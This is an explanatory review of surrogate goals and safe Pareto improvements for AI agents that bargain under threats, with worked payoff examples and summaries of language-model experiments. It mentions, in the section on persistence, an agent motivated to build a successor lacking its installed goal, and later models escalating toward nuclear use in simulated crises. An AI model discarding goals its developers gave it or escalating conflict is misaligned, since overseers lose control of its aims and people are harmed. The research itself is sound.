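# Implementing surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements in machine-learning systems

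## Threats, surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an AI agent so that other parties can aim their threats at something harmless. The agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, has no stake in this goal. The agent responds to threats against this goal just as it would to threats against the principal's real interests, so a party trying to extract something from the agent can do equally well by threatening the harmless thing. If the agent refuses and the other party carries out the threat, the principal loses nothing. Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies the agents would otherwise have used.

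Interest in these ideas comes from research on conflict between AI systems. As people hand more decisions to these systems, the systems will deal with one another more often, sometimes with opposed goals. Until recently the work was conceptual and mathematical. Then Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, built surrogate goals into agents that run on language models and measured how the agents behaved. The theory mostly concerns whether a surrogate goal would help a principal whose agent had one. There is much less evidence on the empirical question of whether developers can reliably put such a goal into a trained system.

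### One threat in numbers

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of Bob, who has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent, and Alice, who wants Bob out of the local market. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves. She has no use for the advertisements except as leverage.

The remaining figures are made up. Leaving the market would cost Bob $150 and is worth $200 to Alice. The advertisements would cost Bob $300. His agent gives in to the threat 70% of the time (its concession rate), and Alice always carries out the threat when the agent refuses. Bob's expected loss is then 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 300 = $195, and Alice's expected gain is 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 100 = $110.

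Now Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money. The agent cares about this exactly as much as it cares about preventing her from spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead. The agent still gives in 70% of the time, and a refusal still costs her $100.

| | Alice threatens advertisements | Alice threatens to burn $100 |
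|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in (70%) | Bob −150, Alice +200 | Bob −150, Alice +200 |
| Agent refuses (30%) | Bob −300, Alice −100 | Bob 0, Alice −100 |
| Expected result | Bob −195, Alice +110 | Bob −105, Alice +110 |

The threat to run advertisements is the default threat, the one Alice would make if Bob had done nothing. The threat to burn money is the surrogate threat, which costs the threatener as much as the default threat but does not harm the principal.

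The comparison holds for concession rates other than 70%. If the rate is *p*, Alice expects 200*p* − 100(1 − *p*) from either threat, and the switch saves Bob 300(1 − *p*). He would save $180 if his agent gave in 40% of the time and nothing if it always gave in, but neither side loses at any value of *p*, as long as *p* is the same for both threats. Bob therefore doesn't need an opinion about how often his agent should concede or whether Alice's demand is reasonable.

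The surrogate goal does not protect Bob from extortion. He still expects to lose $105, all of it from the cases in which his agent hands over the market. Other defences protect him more but have drawbacks. Bob could commit his agent never to give in, but that leaves Alice worse off, and a threatener who loses by such a commitment may punish Bob for it by harming his real interests. He could pay Alice a fixed sum to leave him alone, but he would have to work out how much she would otherwise have got. Bob can also combine a surrogate goal with tougher measures.

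Equal treatment leaves Alice indifferent between the two threats, so she might run the advertisements anyway. The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes a surrogate goal as one the agent cares about "slightly more" than the original, which gives Alice a reason to choose the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a different remedy, making the agent somewhat less likely to give in to default threats, but note that if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal, Bob has changed how his agent handles real threats. They tested the version with equal responses, partly because they expected it to be harder to build.

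### Where the idea came from

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann published the first account in a 2017 blog post and coined the term.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a hypothetical agent that wants money and cares even more about staying alive. To deflect death threats, it starts to care strongly about preventing a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. It replaces its utility function *U* (a numerical ranking of everything it cares about) with *U* + *V*, where *V* assigns a very negative value to the sphere's existence. The goal is deliberately odd because such spheres do not occur by chance, so the agent can pursue its other aims undisturbed until someone threatens to make one.

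The surrogate goal also has to be independent of the original goal. If the surrogate goal were "prevent murder", a single death threat could target both. Even with independent goals, a threatener might raise the stakes by threatening both at once. Baumann suggests a surrogate whose badness grows without limit, so that someone who wants to make a bigger threat can threaten to create a bigger sphere.

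Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) independently arrived at a similar device from a different worry. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* considers an AI that contains an exact representation of human values. A single error that reversed the sign of its utility function would make it produce whatever humans value least, and an extortionist could use the same representation to find the worst possible threat. One apparent patch is to add a term that ranks a meaningless event below everything else, such as the creation of a piece of paper with a particular long number on it. A system with its sign reversed would then fill the universe with worthless paper, and extortionists would threaten to print it. Yudkowsky thought the patch would fail because the AI would have a motive to remove the added term.

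Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) generalised surrogate goals in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. Their framework covers situations with no clear threatener or target, and it precisely defines "whatever strategies the agents would otherwise have used".

### Safe Pareto improvements

Suppose several parties each send a representative to play a game for them. In game theory, a game gives each player a set of actions, and the combination of chosen actions determines each player's payoff. The parties trust their representatives' skill but cannot predict what they will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the parties can change their representatives' instructions in a way that is certain to leave every party at least as well off.

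Their main example has two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country can raise an army or not, and can demand the desert or yield it. If both send armies to demand it, they fight a war and get −3 each. If both are armed but only one demands the desert, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both arm and yield, they get 1 each. A country with no army facing one that has an army always loses 5, so both will arm, and they may go to war.

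If the countries could put a probability on war, they could agree on some division that beats the average result. But they delegated the decision because they did not trust their own analysis of the game, and game theorists have no agreed way of choosing among several equilibria (combinations of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone). The symmetric equilibrium, in which each side demands with probability 1/4, is one candidate, but Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that real games are often asymmetric and that it is frequently unclear which equilibrium to expect.

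So they look for an improvement that does not depend on probabilities. Both countries tell their representatives to leave the army at home, to choose only between demanding and yielding, and to treat a clash of two unarmed demands as being as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the matching one; otherwise the representative sends the army. The representatives now face the same choice with the same incentives as before, but a breakdown does the countries far less harm.

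| What the representatives would have done | Payoffs | What they do under the new instructions | Real payoffs to the countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand, with armies | −3, −3 | Both demand, without armies | 1, 1 |
| First demands, second yields | 2, 0 | First demands, second yields | 2, 0 |
| First yields, second demands | 0, 2 | First yields, second demands | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | Both yield | 1, 1 |

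Let Π(Γ) be the outcome the representatives would reach in a game Γ, and let *u* be the parties' real payoffs. A modified game Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, with certainty, *u*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ)) for every party. The inequality allows ties, and Γˢ can be an improvement even if the representatives pursue payoffs in it that differ from *u*.

Nobody knows Π(Γ) or Π(Γˢ), so the certainty has to come from a relation between them. An outcome correspondence is a claim about that relation, namely that if the representatives would reach a given outcome in one game, they would reach a particular outcome (or one of a few) in the other. Each row of the table is such a claim. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a modified game is an SPI exactly when some true outcome correspondence pairs every outcome of the original game only with outcomes that are at least as good for everyone. Outcome correspondences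 let the parties rank two games without settling what would happen in either. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) uses them in this way for a principal who chooses which game a group of agents will play.

The correspondence in the table rests on two assumptions about the representatives.

The first assumption is that representatives never play strictly dominated actions, and that deleting these actions from a game does not change how they play what remains. An action is strictly dominated if one alternative does better whatever the other players do. In the original game, this assumption removes the unarmed options and leaves a choice between demanding and yielding, both with an army. Game theorists rarely dispute the principle, but it becomes implausible if the representatives can make binding commitments of their own or will meet again.

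The other assumption is that representatives choose matching actions in isomorphic games, which are games with the same strategic structure. Two games are isomorphic if their actions can be matched one to one so that each player's payoffs in one game equal that player's payoffs in the other, apart from a positive rescaling and a shift. For example, multiplying all of one player's payoffs by two and adding ten gives an isomorphic game. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) relies on essentially the same two assumptions.

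The argument depends more on this second assumption, which is also easier to doubt. Oesterheld and Conitzer restrict it to games with no strictly dominated actions left in them. They also require only one of the possible matchings between two games to hold, because a game can match itself in several ways. Rock–Paper–Scissors is isomorphic to itself with Rock standing for Paper, so if every matching had to hold, a player would have to play Rock and Paper at once. A more practical objection draws on Thomas Schelling's focal points, the options that stand out because of their names or their setting. If people choose by labels, two games with identical payoffs and different labels may come out differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that relevant context should count as part of the game's description, so the assumption would not apply until someone had translated the context as well. Language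 models take in every game as text, so one has to test how far the wording changes their choices.

The two-country agreement requires both sides to change their instructions. Bob's surrogate goal changes only his own agent, while Alice pursues her own interests as usual. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such one-sided improvements unilateral. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) defines an SPI more broadly, as any transformation of the players' strategies that necessarily leaves all of them better off, with no delegation required. None of these definitions implies that the parties will agree to an SPI. A party might refuse if it expects others to demand more once a breakdown is less harmful.

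### How one changes a language model's behaviour

Bob cannot write *V* into a language model's utility function, because the model has no such function to edit. He has to influence the model through the text it receives or through its training.

Prompting means putting instructions, and often a few worked examples, in the model's input. It does not change the model itself.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen pairs of inputs and desired outputs. For example, a developer who wants short answers from a model trains it on questions paired with short answers.

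A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. Oesterheld and colleagues ask, as an example, which college the first-born child of George W. Bush's successor graduated from. Models that had to reply in a single word commonly answered "Yale", where Bush went, while ChatGPT-4 correctly answered "Harvard" when it could first work out who the successor and the child were.

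Scaffolding is program code that calls a model several times, with separate inputs, to complete one task. A developer can therefore control the model's input at each step, so that one call rewrites a threat and another answers the rewritten version with no mention of surrogate goals in its input.

### What an implementation must achieve

Bob's agent must give in to the surrogate threat of burning money as often as it would have given in to the threat of advertisements before anyone intervened. This must hold case by case, since default threats differ in how often they succeed. Telling a model to care about burnt money may not be enough. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that a model that can see the whole arrangement might be less inclined to give in, because the text it reads shows that no real harm will follow.

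The surrogate goal should change nothing else about the agent. The agent should respond to default threats as before, and it should not start giving in to pointless threats, which target neither the original goals nor the surrogate goal, such as the experiment's threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The surrogate goal should also have no effect outside threats, so that the agent does not waste Bob's resources campaigning against an art installation in which someone burns banknotes. This takes more care than in Baumann's example, where the surrogate event is the appearance of a platinum sphere of a specified diameter, because people burn money more often than such spheres appear. Baumann proposed a dormant version, in which the agent disvalues the surrogate event only when it results from a threat. The agent must then distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which is difficult.

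The surrogate goal also has to persist. Yudkowsky's objection to his own patch applies here. An agent that dreads a meaningless event can see that the event is likely only because its own goals single it out, so it has reason to build a successor without that goal. Baumann accepted the problem but did not think it insurmountable. The agent could commit itself to keeping its goals, for instance by valuing their preservation for its own sake, though a blanket ban on change would also block changes made for good reasons. He added that an agent which chooses a whole policy in advance, as updateless decision theory recommends, would not need to alter its goals. It would take threats against the surrogate seriously because that is the best policy for its original goals. Both replies assume an agent that reasons about its own design, but a language model could lose a surrogate goal without such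 reasoning if its developers trained it further for an unrelated purpose.

Finally, Alice has to believe that Bob's agent has the surrogate goal, because her choice of threat depends on what she thinks the agent cares about, not on its actual goals. If she takes the surrogate goal for a ruse, she will threaten the advertisements and the agent will react as it always did, so on Baumann's analysis Bob is no worse off than if he had done nothing, though he is no better off either. An agent that already has the goal also has an incentive to keep quiet about it, since publicity invites threats, so Baumann thought it easier to announce the change before making it. He hoped that advanced AI would ease the problem, because a threatener might be able to check the agent's goals by running a faithful simulation of it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld are more cautious. Showing that a representative follows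 altered goals seems to require a high degree of transparency into how it decides, which seems unattainable when the decisions are made in human minds. They turned instead to commitments that outsiders can verify by watching what the players do, such as agreements to settle a dispute by the result of a symbolic game.

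## How strongly the agent must respond to the substitute threat

A developer building Bob's agent must decide how often the agent should give in when Alice threatens to burn money, compared with when she threatens to run advertisements. The options are equal rates, which Oesterheld and colleagues tested; slightly more concern for the surrogate, which the Center on Long-Term Risk describes; and less willingness to give in to default threats.

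### What a small error costs

Alice will make whichever threat pays her more. With the figures used earlier, a threat that succeeds with probability *q* is worth 300*q* − 100 dollars to her, or $110 when *q* is 70%.

Suppose the finished agent gives in to the surrogate threat only 60% of the time. The surrogate threat is then worth $80 to Alice, less than the $110 the advertisement threat is worth, so she keeps threatening advertisements and Bob's expected loss stays at $195. The same happens at 69%, where the surrogate threat is worth $107. At 72% it is worth $116, so Alice switches to it and Bob expects to lose $108, only $3 more than at exactly 70%.

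The table compares the three targets, taking 68% as an example of a reduced response to default threats.

| Target | Rate for advertisements | Rate for burning money | Worth to Alice | Bob's loss if Alice makes the better-paying threat | Bob's loss if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal responses | 70% | 70% | $110 from either | $105 or $195 | $195 |
| Slightly more for the surrogate | 70% | 72% | $110 and $116 | $108 | $195 |
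| Less for default threats | 68% | 70% | $104 and $110 | $105 | $198 |

The last row looks best as long as Alice understands the arrangement, because she gets the $110 she would have got anyway and Bob loses no more than he must. If she overlooks the surrogate goal, the lower rate costs Bob $3, and a larger reduction costs him more. At a 40% rate for default threats, he would expect to lose $240.

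An agent that gives in to the surrogate threat too often can leave Bob worse off by attracting threats that Alice would not otherwise make. If the number of threats were fixed, even an agent that always gave in to threats to burn money would cost Bob $150 per threat, less than the $195 he loses without a surrogate goal. But if preparing either threat cost Alice $115, the default threat would not be worth making, while the surrogate threat would leave her $1 ahead if the agent gave in 72% of the time. Bob would then expect to lose $108 instead of nothing. Baumann calls a surrogate goal threatener-friendly if it makes threats more attractive and threatener-hostile if it makes them less so. He recommends staying as close to neutral as possible, since a friendly design gives resources to extortionists and a hostile one may provoke punishment.

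The scoring rule in the only direct experiment does not reflect this asymmetry. Oesterheld and colleagues take the squared difference between the agent's rate for surrogate threats after the change and its rate for default threats before the change, averaged over many scenarios. A score of 0.001 corresponds to an error of about three percentage points. The score is the same whether the surrogate rate is three points too low, which leaves Alice using the default threat, or three points too high, which deflects it. A developer who can only hit a target to within three points therefore has reason to aim for 74%, which costs Bob about $111. Alice's choice also depends on both rates after the change, so the developer has to check that the rate for default threats has not risen.

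Equal response is clearly defined in that experiment because the agent can only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that Bob might instead respond to negative advertisements with positive ones, and nobody knows what the equivalent response to burnt money would be. The original threat may also involve a third party whom the surrogate threat does not affect. For such cases they suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

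### Costs the developer cannot see

The arithmetic so far assumes that Bob's developer knows how bad each threat is for Alice. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) points out that Alice may have private information about this. The surrogate goal can then look like the better target to Bob while the original goal remains the better target for Alice.

Suppose the advertisements would also win Alice $40 worth of Bob's customers, which the developer does not know. Carrying out the default threat now costs her a net $60, so the threat is worth 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 60 = $122. The surrogate threat, to which the agent gives in 72% of the time, is still worth $116. Alice therefore makes the default threat, and Bob's expected loss returns to $195, although the developer built exactly the agent he intended. The agent would have had to give in to the surrogate threat more than 74%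 of the time for Alice to prefer it.

The opposite error is also possible. If a libel suit would raise Alice's cost to $500, the default threat is worth −$10 to her, so she would never have made it. The surrogate threat is still worth $116, so the surrogate goal has created a new threat.

Baumann's remedy for the first kind of error is a more threatener-friendly surrogate goal, which makes the second kind worse. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, derives the terms of this trade-off. Let θ_O be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal and θ_S her payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate. Only she knows these numbers, and she chooses the surrogate if θ_S > θ_O. Let *T* be the harm that an executed default threat does to the target, and *p* the probability that the threatener carries out her threat. The surrogate goal then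 saves the target, on average,

*p* · *T* · P(θ_S > θ_O).

It also weakens his bargaining position, because a threatener who loses less when talks fail can hold out for more. Baumann estimates this loss with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. The expected loss comes to

*k* · E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)] / 2,

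where *k*, between 0 and 1, stands for how credible the threat is.

In his example, both payoffs follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the designer chooses how much higher the average payoff is for the surrogate than for the original goal. The next table applies his formulas to Bob, with *T* = $300, *p* = 0.3, *k* = 1 and a standard deviation of $50.

| Average cost advantage of the surrogate threat | Chance that Alice chooses it | Harm avoided | Bargaining loss | Net gain to Bob |
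|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $45 | $14 | $31 |
| $50 | 76% | $68 | $30 | $38 |
| $100 | 92% | $83 | $51 | $32 |
| $150 | 98% | $88 | $75 | $13 |

The best of these four designs for Bob still leaves about a quarter of the threats aimed at his real interests. Which design is best depends on the stakes, because the harm avoided is proportional to *T* and the bargaining loss does not depend on *T*. If the advertisements would cost Bob $3,000, the $150 advantage would be the best of the four. Baumann likewise concludes that surrogate goals may not be worthwhile in every case but could still be worth using where an executed threat would be very bad.

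His example treats the two payoffs as independent. If they rise and fall together, their difference varies less, so a smaller advantage is enough. This supports the suggestion in Baumann's original post that the surrogate goal's vulnerability to threats should vary with circumstances in much the same way as the original goal's. Baumann also considers a rule that assigns a different surrogate goal to each environment. If Alice burns the amount the advertisements would cost, she spends the same but has no chance of gaining customers from them and no risk of being sued over them.

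Better information about Alice would help, but threats work partly because the target is uncertain about the threatener. In the simplest version of Baumann's model, the target can safely ignore a threatener who is known to lose by carrying out her threat, because she has no reason to do so once the target has refused. The threat works only if the target thinks she might gain by following through, for instance in reputation. This problem doesn't arise in the running example because Alice always carries out her threats.

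### When Alice has doubts

Alice also has to estimate how Bob's agent will respond. Suppose she is 90% confident that the surrogate goal is real and expects an agent without it to ignore threats to burn money. If an agent with the goal gives in 70% of the time, she expects a 63% chance of success, which makes the surrogate threat worth $89 to her. The agent would have to give in more than 78% of the time for her to choose the surrogate threat. If her confidence fell below 70%, she would not choose it even if the agent always gave in.

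Alice's payoff rises linearly with the concession rate, so only her average estimate of that rate matters. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, shows that other threateners may switch only if the surrogate looks much more vulnerable than the original goal. In one of his examples, the threatener finds a nearly invulnerable target disastrous and a highly vulnerable one only modestly better than an average one. If she knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly, and the logarithm of her estimate for the surrogate has a standard deviation of 1, then by his formula she switches only if the surrogate looks, on average, more than about 2.7 times as vulnerable.

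Such doubts are hard to remove by demonstration, because people infer an agent's values largely from what it does, and a well-designed surrogate goal doesn't change what the agent does when there is no threat. Baumann sees a direct conflict between credibility and non-interference. Bob's agent could spend some of Bob's money preventing banknotes from being burned, which would be evidence of the goal but would also waste the money. Baumann would prefer to solve this by building AI systems whose goals can be inspected.

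The longer version of *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that threateners often judge a target by what they know of similar targets. In a fistfight, people aim for the face because nearly everyone hates being hit there, and they will not believe an opponent who claims to dread a tap on the chest. If Alice judges Bob's agent by what she knows of agents in general, many principals would have to adopt the same surrogate goal before she took Bob's seriously. The post also notes that a punch can knock someone out and end the fight, which a tap cannot do. Advertisements can likewise leave Bob too poor to resist the next demand. A surrogate threat without these side effects is worth less to Alice, even if its direct cost is the same.

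### Changing the concessions without changing the goal

An appendix to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* distinguishes two uses of the term "surrogate goal". A surrogate goal in the strict sense changes the agent's preferences so that it dislikes burnt money for its own sake, whereas a concession-equivalent policy changes only how often the agent gives in.

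For a cost ratio α, a policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the agent is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. With α = 1, this is the equal-response target. With α slightly above 1, say 1.01, the agent responds to a threat to burn $99 roughly as it would to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. Alice still succeeds 70% of the time but loses a dollar less when she fails, so the surrogate threat is worth $110.30 to her, while Bob's expected loss stays at $105.

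This gives Alice the same kind of incentive as a 72% concession rate, but by reducing the threat's downside for her rather than raising its chance of success. The agenda argues that neither side then has a reason to change how much it demands, apart from a very small increase on Alice's side, so it calls the arrangement an approximate SPI.

A larger α can make up for Alice's doubts about the policy. If she is 90% confident in it, she will switch to the surrogate threat once burning about $43 affects the agent as much as $100 of advertisements, which is an α of about 2.3. But below about 79% confidence, she would prefer the advertisements even if the surrogate threat cost her nothing.

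A policy should have fewer side effects than a goal, because a rule that applies only to threats gives the agent no reason to prevent money from being burned when no one is making a threat. But the agent then has to recognise threats reliably, as it would with Baumann's dormant goal. The experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues mainly measures how often the agent gives in, so it is closer to a test of a policy than of a goal in the strict sense.

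A surrogate goal may be easier to verify than a policy. To trust a policy, Alice must know how the agent would have responded to the advertisement threat, which she is not making. In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk asks whether a surrogate goal could avoid this requirement, but leaves the question open. If Bob delegates fully to an agent with the goal, Alice might only need to confirm that the agent's goals have changed. This advantage is doubtful for current language models because they have no written utility function for Alice to read. She would have to infer the goal from the same sort of behaviour that would reveal a policy.

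### Bob's reason to toughen his agent

The case for surrogate goals depends on Bob leaving his agent's concession rate where it was. Once the surrogate goal works, he has a reason to lower it. Lowering the rate by one percentage point adds $1.50 to his expected loss under the threat of advertisements, but reduces that loss by $1.50 under the threat to burn money.

Suppose Bob builds an agent that gives in to both threats 40% of the time. It passes any test of equal response, but either threat is now worth only $20 to Alice. She would have had $110 if surrogate goals did not exist, so the change is no longer a Pareto improvement. Even if Bob doesn't intend this, he will end up with agents that give in less often if he keeps whichever ones lose him the least money.

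The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and considers two conditions that a wary counterpart might impose. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the SPI. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known, before settling them, that the other side would not take part. If concession rates count as part of an agent's demands, Bob's 40% agent meets the first condition, since it treats advertisements and burnt money alike. It fails the second, because Bob would have chosen 70% if he had expected advertisements. The agenda does not settle whether the second condition is necessary.

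One reply is that Bob can commit to the rate he would have chosen if advertisements were the only possible threat. That rate is hard to establish. A developer can use the model's behaviour before the intervention as a baseline, as Oesterheld and colleagues did, which would reveal a drop from 70% to 40%. But the baseline is suspect if the developer trained the model expecting to add a surrogate goal later. In a remark quoted in the agenda, Oesterheld says it would be a problem if he spent years making training decisions differently because he knew that surrogate goals were coming.

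Another reply is to let the agent set its own concession rate after it has acquired the surrogate goal. Burnt money is then a loss by the agent's own standards, so it has the same reason to give in as it would under a default threat. This works only if the developer installs the goal before anyone fixes the rate. It is also a reason to give the agent a surrogate goal rather than a policy, because an agent that merely follows a concession rule loses nothing by its own standards when Alice burns her money.

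## How language models react to threats without a surrogate goal

To make Bob's agent treat the two kinds of threat equally, a developer measures how often it gives in to real threats and tries to reproduce that rate for threats to burn money. This only makes sense if the agent already responds reasonably to real threats.

The theory assumes that a target weighs how much harm the threatened act would do, how likely the threatener is to carry it out, and how much the target would lose by conceding. The advertisements would cost Bob $300, and leaving the market would cost him $150. In a single encounter, his agent should give in only if it thinks Alice is more than 50% likely to run the advertisements after a refusal. If the advertisements would cost Bob only $100, the agent should refuse even if it is certain that she would run them. It should always refuse a threat that wouldn't harm Bob,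 such as a threat to bake pineapple pizzas. If Alice might threaten Bob again, the agent has another reason to refuse, because conceding can invite further demands.

A language model may act for a principal who is being threatened, as Bob's agent does, or play a character under threat, such as the leader of a country in a war game. Both situations show how the model weighs a concession against a loss, which is the behaviour a surrogate goal has to preserve. Users sometimes threaten the model itself, for instance by saying they will delete it unless it answers correctly. Such prompts are not relevant to surrogate goals, because there is no outside party whose threat the user would want to deflect.

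### Giving in to pointless threats

Before building any surrogate goals, Oesterheld and colleagues tested how models respond when someone threatens a user. In one of their scenarios, a fraudulent company called ScamCo tells David, a restaurant owner, to buy an entry in its business directory. If he refuses, ScamCo will spend money spreading damaging rumours about him. In a second version, ScamCo threatens to burn the same sum, and in a third, it threatens something irrelevant. The model has to give in or refuse.

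Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often gave in to these as much as to default threats. Oesterheld and colleagues describe both patterns in general terms, without rates for particular models, so the size of the problem is unclear. The comparison is still informative because the context and the demand are the same in each version and only the threatened act differs. If a model buys the directory entry equally often whether refusing would ruin David's reputation or do him no harm, its decision doesn't depend on the threatened harm.

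Oesterheld and colleagues guess that the cause is the text models learn from. People rarely make pointless threats, so if a character in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread, the reader will suspect that the target has some reason to dread the bread. Because the threat is evidence that the target cares, a model trained to continue such texts may well predict that the target will concede.

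If the guess is right, these models overestimate the harm rather than ignore it. Even without a surrogate goal, they might make the same inference about threats to burn money and give in. A developer could test the guess by telling the model that David does not care about the bread. Concessions should fall sharply if the model was inferring hidden stakes and hardly change if it simply tends to give in.

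Some evidence suggests that language models tend to give way in bargaining even without threats. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), humans and language models negotiated a price that could fall between $225,000 and $235,000. Humans reliably settled near the middle and scored 0.60 to 0.65 on an index of how rigidly they held their position. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.04, which suggests that it yields too early. A model that yields this easily might buy ScamCo's directory entry whatever ScamCo threatened. To isolate the effect of a threat, an experimenter therefore needs to know how often the model accepts the same demand without one.

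Forceful language alone does not seem to produce concessions. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) had 17 models bargain for a user and varied only the wording of the other side's messages. Urgent language raised the agents' breach rate by one percentage point, which was not distinguishable from chance, and appeals to authority did not change it. This counts slightly against the idea that models give in to pointless threats because the threats sound aggressive, although none of these messages threatened anyone with harm.

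Concession rates are also hard to measure precisely, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 answers per scenario. If the true rate is 70%, an estimate from 20 answers will typically be off by about ten percentage points, so the rate for any one scenario is rough even when the average over 101 scenarios is fairly precise. Models also occasionally declined to respond to the threat, and the researchers then sampled again. The reported rates therefore exclude these cases, although a deployed agent that declined to answer Alice would in effect have refused her.

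### Why neither extreme leaves anything to deflect

The next table compares the agent that the theory assumes with three agents that respond to all threats alike. The percentages are invented and show how often each agent gives in before it has a surrogate goal.

| Agent | Advertisements | Burning $100 | $100 of pineapple pizzas | What equal treatment would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs harm | 70% | 0% | 0% | Alice can switch to a harmless threat |
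| Never gives in | 0% | 0% | 0% | Nothing |
| Always gives in | 100% | 100% | 100% | Nothing |
| Ignores what the threat is about | 70% | 70% | 70% | Nothing |

An agent that never gives in already treats the advertisement threat and the money-burning threat equally, so Oesterheld and colleagues note that implementing a surrogate goal in such a model is trivial. The surrogate goal is also of little use to Bob. Neither threat is worth making, since each would cost Alice $100 and win no concession. If she misjudges the agent and threatens advertisements anyway, she has no reason to prefer burning money, because the agent treats both threats the same, and Bob loses $300 when she follows through. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether refusing every threat is a reasonable strategy.

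An agent that always gives in to threats costs Bob $150 each time. A surrogate goal saves him nothing, because Alice never has to carry out a threat.

The agent in the last row behaves as though it already had a surrogate goal, since Alice can threaten to burn $100 and expect the usual $110. But it behaves as though it had such a goal for every possible event. If Alice threatens to spend $5 on a pizza, she can expect 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 5 = $138.50, which is more than she can expect from threatening to run the advertisements. People who couldn't afford an advertising campaign can make the same threat. Bob's developer would first have to stop the agent from giving in to pointless threats, because a surrogate goal is only useful if the agent responds differently to real and harmless threats without it.

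An agent like this is also useless for testing, because it would pass a test of equal response without any intervention, and a researcher could not tell a method that works from one that does nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that made the models' responses to default threats more varied and told the models not to give in to pointless ones. The default behaviour in their main experiment is partly a result of these prompts, so it shows little about what an uninstructed model would do.

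### Threats against an agent that acts for a user

Few other experiments put a threatened model in the position of Bob's agent. When Smith, Guo and colleagues wrote *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), they knew of no earlier study devoted to coercion between AI agents, though they cite work by Karbing and colleagues from the same year on how such agents reason about threats and offers. One of their experiments comes close to Bob's situation. Two agents negotiate a meeting time for their users over at most 12 turns, and one tries to secure its user's preferred slot by threatening and penalizing the other.

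Coercion got the threatening agent's user a better result in some negotiations, but others ended without a deal, which largely offset the gains. So the threatened agents sometimes gave in and sometimes held out.

This is encouraging for surrogate goals, which have threats to deflect only if some threats succeed and others fail. However, the experiment did not pair real threats with pointless ones, so it cannot show whether the agents responded to the threatened harm or to being pressured.

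### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

More evidence exists on models that play a threatened character. Rivera et al. (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer simulated crises in which the models could build reputations and make or ignore explicit threats.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played games in which each player led a fictional nuclear power. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. Every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions. The models saw only verbal descriptions of these actions, which ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and population centres. Before choosing,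 each model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move in writing. It then declared what it intended to do, along with any conditional threat, and chose its real action separately.

Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 77 of these cases (27%). Opponents also de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at or above the level of nuclear signalling. For the actual use of nuclear weapons, Payne gives a rate of 18% in the main text but 14% (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix.

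De-escalation in this count means choosing a less aggressive action than before, which falls far short of giving the threatener what it demanded. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from symbolic gestures of restraint to unconditional surrender, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The most accommodating action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

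Payne suggests two explanations. Training may let models learn to escalate but not to capitulate, or the models may treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation. Either would be a problem for surrogate goals, because a threatener gains nothing by redirecting threats that never succeed. But the design of the game is a simpler explanation.

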